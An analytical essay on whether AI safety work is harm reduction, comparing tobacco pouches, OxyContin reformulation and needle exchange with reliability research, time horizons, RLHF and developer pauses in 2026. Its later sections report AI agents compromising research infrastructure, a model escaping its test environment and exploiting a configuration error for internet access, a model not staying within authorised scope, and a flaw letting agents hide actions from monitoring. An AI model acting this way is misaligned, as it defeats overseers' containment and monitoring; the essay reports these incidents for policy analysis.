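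The evidence about the whole population is weaker. A company study found that some adults who both smoked and used ZYN had stopped smoking, even without the new claim on the label. In survey data from 2022 and 2023, about 1.8 percent of adults who had tried pouches had never used tobacco before, by the FDA's unweighted count. But those figures cover only adults, and pouch use has grown since. *FDA Clears Zyn* (Colliver, 2026) reports that popularity among youth and young adults nearly quadrupled from 2022, although overall use remained in the low single digits. The FDA judged that the benefit to smokers who switch outweighs the risk to young people and other non-users. The inequality makes that plausible for a product this much less harmful than cigarettes, but the judgment depends on a forecast of how many new users there will be.

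Even a good test depends on who applies it. NOTUS's *FDA Lowers Risk Profile for RFK Jr.’s Preferred Nicotine Pouches* reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. prompted the president's interest in authorising more pouches and oversaw a series of departures from the FDA over the issue. This doesn't show that the agency got the science wrong. The reviewers published their reasoning, and critics can check it against the later studies the company must carry out, whereas smokers in the 1970s had no comparable way to check what "light" meant.

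### The OxyContin reformulation

OxyContin is a tablet of the opioid oxycodone that its maker, Purdue Pharma, designed to release the drug over about 12 hours. People discovered that they could crush the original tablet and snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced it with a tablet that is hard to crush and turns into a thick gel in water. Patients who swallowed the new tablet as prescribed still got the same drug.

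Purdue also had a commercial reason to make the change. The patent on the original tablet was due to expire in April 2013, which would have let other companies sell cheap copies. That month the FDA decided that Purdue had withdrawn the original for safety reasons and refused to accept generic versions of it. It also let Purdue describe the new tablet's resistance to abuse on the label. The new version had its own patents, so the safety improvement helped protect Purdue's sales. The new tablet may still have been worth introducing, but the company had a strong interest in the conclusion that the old version was too dangerous for anyone to sell.

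The new tablet did reduce abuse of OxyContin. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed 2,566 people entering treatment for opioid dependence between July 2009 and March 2012. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6 percent before the change to 12.8 percent by the end. Of the 103 people they questioned in more detail, about a quarter had found a way around the new design, and two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. People in treatment are not typical of all users, and 103 is a small group, so these answers describe what happened to some users but don't measure how deaths changed nationally.

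Two teams of economists then studied how the new tablet affected deaths. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) found that heroin deaths rose most in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common before 2010, as would be expected if the new tablet had pushed people to heroin. They attributed as much as 80 percent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new tablet. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. They estimated that the new tablet did not reduce combined deaths from heroin and other opioids, because each death it prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

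These estimates could be too high because other changes may have affected the same states at about the same time. Heroin was becoming easier to get in some places, and police and regulators were closing clinics that sold prescriptions freely. Still, the sharp turn in the trend and the differences between states make it likely that the reformulation caused a substantial part of the increase. The studies cover only the first few years. A tablet that is harder to abuse may also stop some people from ever becoming addicted, but that benefit would take longer to appear.

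Making OxyContin safer led some people to inject heroin instead, which also brought back the problem that needle exchanges were meant to solve. Hepatitis C spreads through shared needles, and *A Transitioning Epidemic* (Powell, Alpert and Pacula, 2019) found that infections rose by 222 percent in states with above-median OxyContin misuse before the change, compared with 75 percent in the other states.

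Purdue's tablet differs from light cigarettes because its safety feature worked. Laboratory tests of how hard the tablet was to crush, and even surveys of OxyContin abuse, would have shown success. Researchers found the harm only when they counted deaths and infections from other drugs. A population-wide test therefore has to include the products people might use instead.

### Checking an AI developer's claims

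The smoking machine gave misleading results because companies designed their cigarettes around its protocol. A safety test for an AI system can fail in the same way if a developer trains the system to pass it, or if the system behaves differently once customers are using it. Someone outside the company therefore needs to measure how the system behaves in actual use, including the harm it does to people other than its users, just as researchers eventually measured nicotine in smokers' blood.

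By late 2026 American AI developers had accepted some outside checks, mostly by choice. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a developer that ignores it mainly risks its reputation, whereas a tobacco company that advertises a product as safer without an order breaks the law.

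Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company as another check. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). Such evaluators could find problems that a test of the finished product would miss. Tobacco companies knew long before the public did that smokers would compensate. An independent scientist inside one of them might have shortened that delay, but only if allowed to publish. The value of embedded evaluators likewise depends on whether they can report bad news without the developer's consent, and whether the developer can remove them.

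Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law, but they do not begin until 2028, and several generations of models may come out before then. An audit is also narrower than the modified-risk test if the auditor checks only whether a developer has followed its own safety policy. OpenAI, for example, could pass such an audit without the auditor finding out whether the public was any safer.

Control over safety claims is weaker still. A state can challenge a misleading claim in court, as California is doing with OpenAI, but only after the developer has made it. Tobacco law requires a seller to prove a safety claim before making it. An equivalent rule for AI would bar a developer from advertising a model as safer until it had shown, with evidence from actual use, that the model reduced total harm to customers and outsiders.

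Governments could not simply copy the tobacco procedure. Swedish Match applied to make its claim about ZYN in April 2024 and waited almost 27 months for a decision. In that time, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model under review. Evidence from use is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because a system may cause no serious harm for months and then cause a great deal. A faster procedure might let a developer begin with a limited release, require it to report incidents to an outside body, and give that body the power to stop wider deployment.

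The Institute of Medicine's warning about mistaken acceptance applies here because a developer that wrongly believes a system is safe may give it access that is hard to take back. That risk is a reason to demand proof before release, but it doesn't count against trying to make the system safer. An engineer who defends safety work as harm reduction should therefore not rely on the employer's own figures to show that harm has fallen.

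## How does a gain in reliability become a gain in capability?

Making an AI system more reliable often makes it more capable, because a system that makes fewer mistakes can finish longer tasks. A clean needle, by contrast, doesn't make heroin stronger. The harm reduction argument assumes that the help doesn't enlarge the activity, and reliability work can violate that assumption by changing the system itself, even before customers or competitors react.

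### Small errors over long tasks

Suppose an agent has to complete a task of *n* steps in order. It gets each step right with probability *p*, mistakes on different steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. To find the length of task that it finishes half the time, set *p*ⁿ equal to 0.5 and solve for *n*:

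*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 or 0.99 gives the length for a stricter standard. The table shows how many steps the agent can manage.

| Success per step | Finishes half the time | Finishes 80% of the time | Finishes 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting an agent's error rate from one step in 100 to one in 1,000 increases the length of task it can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693. The agent has learned nothing new, since it could already do every step. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can finish at any given success rate.

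Catching mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent errs on one step in 100 but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the agent can again manage 693 steps. A safety researcher might build such a self-check to stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, but it would also let the agent work ten times as long before failing.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to explain why progress can look slow on short tests while the length of the tasks a model can complete grows quickly. A model that completes one-step tasks half the time must raise its accuracy per step from 50 to about 71 percent to complete two-step tasks as often. Going from 64 steps to 128 at the same success rate only requires an improvement from 98.9 to 99.5 percent, which would barely show on a test of single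 steps.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether real models have one. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. By the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Its error rate must have risen, because a constant rate would have had to be about 4.5 percent per turn to produce that result, and the model made hardly any errors at the start.

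One cause was the model's own earlier mistakes. When the researchers rewrote the conversation to contain more wrong totals, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Accuracy still fell somewhat when the history was fully correct, which suggests that the length of the conversation also matters. If mistakes make later mistakes more likely, preventing an early one also prevents some later ones, and a reliability gain is worth more than the formula implies.

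Larger models were just as prone to copy their own mistakes. Letting models "think", or write out their reasoning before answering, fixed this. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single turn, while its thinking counterpart R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Developers built thinking models mainly to solve harder problems, and the gain in reliability was a side effect. Judged only by its result, this work could equally be called safety research or capability research.

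*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a later study of agents making business decisions, also found that failures become more frequent as a task goes on. Its projections are harder to use. It reports an average success rate of 0.61 per step and projects 42 percent success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2 percent.

### Time horizons

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so researchers often measure their length by how long a person would take. The usual measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people from one second to 30 hours. METR timed people on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each, and fitted a curve relating success to task length. A model's 50 percent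 time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, which is usually much less.

The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use. The first two are reliability in the ordinary sense, though the explanation rests on the researchers' reading of a small sample of failed attempts. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. The two samples are not strictly comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

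An agent that keeps repeating a failed action is a nuisance, and a hazard if the action is dangerous. Correcting this makes the agent safer and also raises its time horizon, one of the best-known measures of capability. The overlap is partly a matter of definition, because a time horizon combines how long a task is with how often the model succeeds at it. But both also matter to anyone deciding whether to delegate a task.

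### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of the *p*ⁿ argument that doesn't require anyone to count steps. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

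S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In this model, the failure rate determines both reliability and capability, so one cannot change without the other. Halving the failure rate doubles the length of task the agent can finish at any given success rate.

Under the model, the 80 percent horizon should also be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's original data, the horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough given the noise in the data.

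Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, fits a constant failure rate much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR first put the model's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.09. With a constant failure rate and the same 50 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

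### What the gap means

Part of the gap probably comes from how METR fits its curve. The curve has two parameters, the 50 percent horizon *h* and a slope *β*, and together they fix the 80 percent horizon:

80 percent horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

A low *β* means a flat curve and a wide gap between the two horizons. Because the curve has only two parameters to fit results on everything from one-second questions to day-long projects, a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten all of it. METR (2026) demonstrated this in March with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes.

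The first figures for Opus 4.5 also came from a faulty fit, which METR corrected that month. The mistake made all the curves slightly too flat and generally lowered 80 percent horizons. The 50 percent figure was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) re-measured it in January on a larger set of tasks and got 320 minutes, but did not publish a new 80 percent figure with it. The ratio of 0.09 is therefore only a rough measure of how unreliable Opus 4.5 was.

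Some of the gap is likely to be real, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50 percent success rate was therefore an average over tasks with very different chances of success.

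Mixing easy and hard tasks widens the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons even if the failure rate within every task is constant, as Ord pointed out in a footnote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of 30 hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Averaging the two curves gives a 50 percent horizon of about 130 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 22 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is about 0.16, half of what a single failure rate would give.

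Another explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. He relied on Gus Hamilton's analysis, which fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which a parameter *k* below 1 means the failure rate falls. Most models had a *k* of about 0.6, which implies a ratio of about 0.15. This is closer to the figure for Opus 4.5 but still above it. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k* and was puzzled that its estimate was similar to those of other models.

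A falling failure rate would conflict with Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where errors became more common with each turn. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curves cannot show whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve in all three cases. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. For example, a model with an even chance on every task and a model that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails the rest both have an average success rate of 50 percent. If each task is attempted twice, the first model will succeed both times on a quarter of the tasks, and the second on half.

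Zhao applied this idea to METR's records of individual attempts and found no good evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. In the older of two data releases, the results suggested that the rate rises for the five leading models. The evidence for a rise was weaker in the newer release, and the effect disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Even a clear result could mean only that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a person needs. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting, so it is best treated as a serious objection to Ord's second view rather than a replacement for it.

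If mistakes fall at random across steps, anything that makes a model more careful, including safety work, lets it complete longer tasks. If the model always fails at some tasks, more care in using what it already knows won't help with those. In the GPT-5 example, suppose the model succeeded half the time on the mixed third of tasks. Succeeding every time on those tasks would raise its overall success rate from 50 to 67 percent, and any further gain would require new skills. So a reliability gain becomes a capability gain, but the *p*ⁿ formula overstates its size for models whose failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

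### Reliability apart from success

Researchers have also tried to measure reliability separately from how often a system succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. To measure consistency, a tester runs an agent several times on each task, finds its success rate *q* on each, and averages (2*q* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent scores 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Robustness compares accuracy under normal conditions with accuracy when, for example, a tool breaks. Predictability measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

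By these definitions, an agent can become more reliable without becoming more capable. But predictability makes an agent more useful even if it never solves another problem, so the distinction does little to support the harm reduction argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right but doesn't indicate which ones, so somebody has to check all 100. If it could flag the 20 failures perfectly, a person would only need to redo those, and the developer could give the agent far more work with the same staff.

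Better average reliability may also do little to prevent the worst harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, and recommends measuring what an agent does throughout a task as well as the final result. An engineer could make an agent more capable and useful by eliminating thousands of formatting errors, without reducing the chance that it breaks into someone else's computers.

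The practical value of a reliability gain is hard to estimate because researchers know least about the strictest standards of reliability, which matter most to many users. METR (2026) pointed out in January that some work is worth automating only if success rates exceed 98 percent, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, but METR's test set had 228 tasks in total. Ord found that two curves that fit the existing data about equally well gave 99 percent horizons that differed by a factor of 20.

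### Training with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that made AI more useful. Safety researchers helped develop it because it is hard to write down exactly what people want from an AI system, and easier to ask which of two answers they prefer. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

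OpenAI used the method in 2022 to make InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much better at applying its knowledge to the request, though it had no more knowledge than the larger one. For most customers, that ability makes a model worth using.

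Paul Christiano, who had led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF had so far contributed little to companies' income, since simpler techniques such as imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. In his view, holding it back would at best have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress more abrupt once developers found out. He also thought that researchers could not make much progress on harder safety problems without first trying the basic solutions.

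Critics replied that he was underrating ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with the same method and released in November 2022. Its success drew money and attention to the whole field. Much of the dispute is about timing, because both sides can agree that developers would eventually have found some way to make models follow instructions. RLHF had little effect on the pace of AI if it brought that forward by a few weeks, but the effect could outweigh the safety benefit if it brought forward a large wave of investment by a year or more. Nobody has a good measurement of how much sooner these things happened because of RLHF.

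Christiano's point that others would have developed RLHF anyway is the first premise of the harm reduction argument, applied to a technique. But if other researchers would soon have produced the same gain in capability, they would soon have produced the same gain in safety too, and the original work deserves less credit for either. To show a net benefit, a defender of the work has to explain why the safety gain depended on safety researchers more than the capability gain did. Christiano tries to explain this with his claim about harder problems, which is the more important part of his case.

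### Which safety tests track capability

If capability and safety often improve together, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine these into one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test scores. They compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety test to see how closely the two matched.

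A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that test. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
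| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
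| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The tests near the top mostly measure what a model knows or understands, even when the subject is ethics or truth, while those near the bottom measure how it tends to behave. A model may learn what honesty requires and still flatter the user. Ren and colleagues noticed this pattern but warned against relying on it, because they found it hard to predict which tests would track capability without calculating the figure.

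The calibration results depend heavily on the choice of measure. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also rewards a model for being right more often. Another, which measures only the mismatch between confidence and results, had a correlation of 0.20. By the second measure, chat models were worse calibrated than the base models they came from. Training that made models more helpful in conversation may therefore have made their confidence less trustworthy.

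*Safetywashing* provides only indirect evidence on whether safety work increases capability. A high correlation means that better models generally score better on a safety test, but it doesn't prove that raising a model's safety score will make it more capable. The sample also mixed very small models with much larger ones, which tends to raise correlations, and included models such as Llama-3 that are now more than two years old. The exact figures may not hold for current systems, particularly for habits such as flattery that developers have since had reason to train against. The paper's finding about measurement is more robust. A developer that reports a higher score on one of the tests most correlated with capability has not shown that its safety team achieved more than a bigger model would have.

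### Differential progress

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who both worked on *Safetywashing*, had earlier proposed a way to judge such claims. They argued that safety research should make systems safer than they would have become through the normal growth of capability. This is differential progress, and it can be written as a simple subtraction. Let *ΔS* be the gain in safety from a piece of work and *ΔC* the gain in capability. If each unit of capability usually brings *b* units of safety with it, then

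differential progress = *ΔS* − *bΔC*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models usually gain 8 points on a safety test for every 10 points of capability, so *b* is 0.8. A technique that adds 8 points of safety and 10 of capability makes no differential progress, because waiting for a better model would have given the same result. A technique that adds 8 points of safety and 1 of capability makes 7.2 points of differential progress.

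A clean syringe passes this test easily because it doesn't make the drug stronger. Ren and colleagues point to work on model robustness that also passes, having raised safety markedly without necessarily adding general capability. But a more capable system can do more damage when someone misuses it, even if it is less likely to cause an accident. A technique that adds 20 points of safety and 10 of capability makes 12 points of differential progress, yet the extra capability may create dangers that the safety test doesn't measure. Passing shows that the work did more for safety than ordinary progress would have, but whether total harm falls depends on what people do with the added capability.

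### AI research done by AI

When developers use AI to build better AI, as Quinn expects them to, gains in reliability and capability help produce further gains in both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

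The agents still needed a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it relies on an AI system to classify the sessions. Some interventions may also have been researchers changing their requests rather than correcting the agent's mistakes. OpenAI still concluded that agents need significant steering, especially on complex tasks, and that this takes up researchers' time.

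Research is also a chain of steps. OpenAI notes that researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add what works to the next model. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. If an agent handled each of six such stages correctly 90 percent of the time, it would complete all six without help only 53 percent of the time. At 99 percent per stage, that would rise to 94 percent. This improvement in reliability would speed up the work considerably, even if the agent contributed no new research ideas.

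A tenfold cut in errors would speed up research by much less than ten times. OpenAI mentions computing power as another limit, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. METR also warned that doubling a time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways.

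But this effect is uncomfortable for an engineer in Quinn's position, who expects recursive self-improvement to happen anyway and tries to make it secure by making its agents more dependable. Unreliable agents are one of the things that currently slow it down, so making them more dependable could speed it up. Formal methods could have the same two effects, since a proof makes an agent's code safer and also saves a human researcher time checking it.

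### Safety work that adds little capability

Much safety work does not have this problem. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft doesn't change the model's abilities. Safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, if anything reduce what a customer can do with it. A test that reveals a dangerous ability doesn't make the model more capable either, provided the developer doesn't use the result to strengthen that ability. The comparison with a clean needle is fairly good in these cases, because the help makes each use less dangerous and adds little or nothing to the power of what is being used.

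Stronger containment doesn't make a model more capable, but it can determine how much the developer is willing to run it. After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59 percent in the following week. Better containment would have protected outsiders and also let OpenAI keep more of those experiments running.

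## Is a developer's conduct as fixed as the argument assumes?

OpenAI cut back on Astra experiments in August, which casts some doubt on the harm reduction argument's assumption that developers will carry on whatever anyone else does.

"It's going to happen anyway" can mean that a developer's leaders have made up their minds, so no warning or refusal will change what the company does. It can also mean that the technology will stay much the same, so a safeguard built today will still work next year. Volunteers in Kensington had fairly good grounds for both beliefs, because addiction keeps many people injecting for years and a sterile syringe blocks HIV whatever drug is in it. Both beliefs are much less secure for AI, although drug users' conduct is also less fixed than the comparison suggests.

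### Drug users often stop

Most people who become dependent on a drug eventually stop being dependent on it. *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) used a survey of about 43,000 American adults to estimate how many recover over a lifetime: 84 percent for nicotine, 91 percent for alcohol, 97 percent for cannabis and 99 percent for cocaine. Half of the people dependent on cocaine had recovered within about five years of becoming dependent, while for nicotine it took about 26 years.

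These figures are probably too high for people who inject drugs, because a household survey misses those who have died and most of those in prison or on the street. The estimates also don't cover heroin, and a person can stop being dependent on a drug without giving it up. But they contradict the idea that a drug user's behaviour is settled for life.

Syringe programs may even help people quit drugs. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) says that new users of these programs are five times as likely to enter drug treatment as people who don't use them, and about three times as likely to stop using drugs. Drug Policy Facts reprints the CDC's summary and a 2011 notice from the federal health secretary, who took the fivefold figure from a study published in 2000. According to the notice, the study also found that former exchange clients were more likely to inject much less,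 to stop injecting and to stay in treatment.

Some of this difference may predate the exchange, because people who go looking for clean syringes may already be more ready to change. Researchers have not run a randomised trial to separate this from an effect of the exchange itself, and the director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse said in 2004 that such a trial was not feasible. An effect is plausible, though, because many programs refer people to treatment, and for some clients the exchange is the only health service they ever see.

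The number of people who inject drugs changes too. By one estimate that Drug Policy Facts reprints, nearly 3.7 million American adults injected drugs in 2018, almost three times the roughly 1.3 million that the same method gives for 2011.

This doesn't weaken the case for needle exchange, which requires only that people would keep injecting if the exchange closed, not that their conduct is fixed. Someone who will quit next year still needs a clean syringe tonight, and taking one doesn't prevent them from quitting.

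### How much the developer's response matters

The same weaker condition applies to AI, and it can be written as an inequality. Let *H* be the harm to expect if a developer carries on without help, *d* the fraction of that harm that the help would remove, and *q* the chance that the developer would hold back if it didn't get the help. Suppose for now that holding back removes the harm completely. Expected harm is then (1 − *d*)*H* with help and (1 − *q*)*H* without it, so helping is better when

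*d* > *q*

For a needle exchange, *q* is about zero, since hardly anyone gives up heroin for lack of a clean syringe. For a single AI engineer, *q* is also about zero, but *d* may be too if someone else would take the job and do it equally well.

Both numbers could be much larger for all of a developer's safety workers together. Suppose, with invented figures, that they can remove 30 percent of the expected harm from a training run, but that the developer would be 40 percent likely to cancel the run if they all refused to work on it. Staying would then leave 70 percent of the expected harm, while refusing would leave 60 percent. So whether the argument works for safety workers as a group depends on how readily developers hold back when they lack adequate protection. Several developers faced that situation in 2026.

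### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This supports the view that competition determines what developers do, since Anthropic dropped the promise before it had stopped any training runs.

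Anthropic's conduct was more cautious than its new policy. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise very critical of him.

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. That pause lasted two weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

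OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them, blocked internet access and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A developer certain to release its models whatever the danger would not have done this.

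On November 30, Anthropic announced the longest of these training delays, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had forced the delay.

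Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to teams working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these projects would make up for some of the lost time.

The delay is hard to check from outside. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. The best evidence that the delay was real is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its stock market listing. In it, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and lying in a prospectus risks legal trouble.

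Anthropic kept selling new models in the meantime, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, ten days before its shares began trading. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) describes how OpenAI widened access to its Astra models in early December. The developers' decisions in 2026 were therefore far from fixed, but they changed mostly in timing. A company that lacked adequate protection was quite likely to wait some weeks, but there is little sign that any developer considered giving up.

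That makes *q* in the inequality high for a delay and low for a permanent stop. A six-week delay helps only if the developer uses the time well or others get time to prepare, because the delay itself doesn't remove the harm from a dangerous model.

Safety work also differs from needle exchange because it ends these pauses. OpenAI restarted training in October because its staff had repaired the containment, and Anthropic plans to start pretraining once its security and alignment are good enough. People in Kensington didn't stop injecting while they waited for clean syringes, so providing syringes could not have led them to start again.

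Safety workers also help find the reasons to pause. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. If nobody with that skill were willing to look, a developer might run the same experiments without knowing how dangerous they were. A mass refusal could make *q* smaller than it appears from the 2026 pauses, because those pauses happened at companies with safety staff.

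### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures in a later copy. It warned that companies could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing down, rather than asking their employers to stop, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

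Amodei (2026) took up the idea two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do without being asked.

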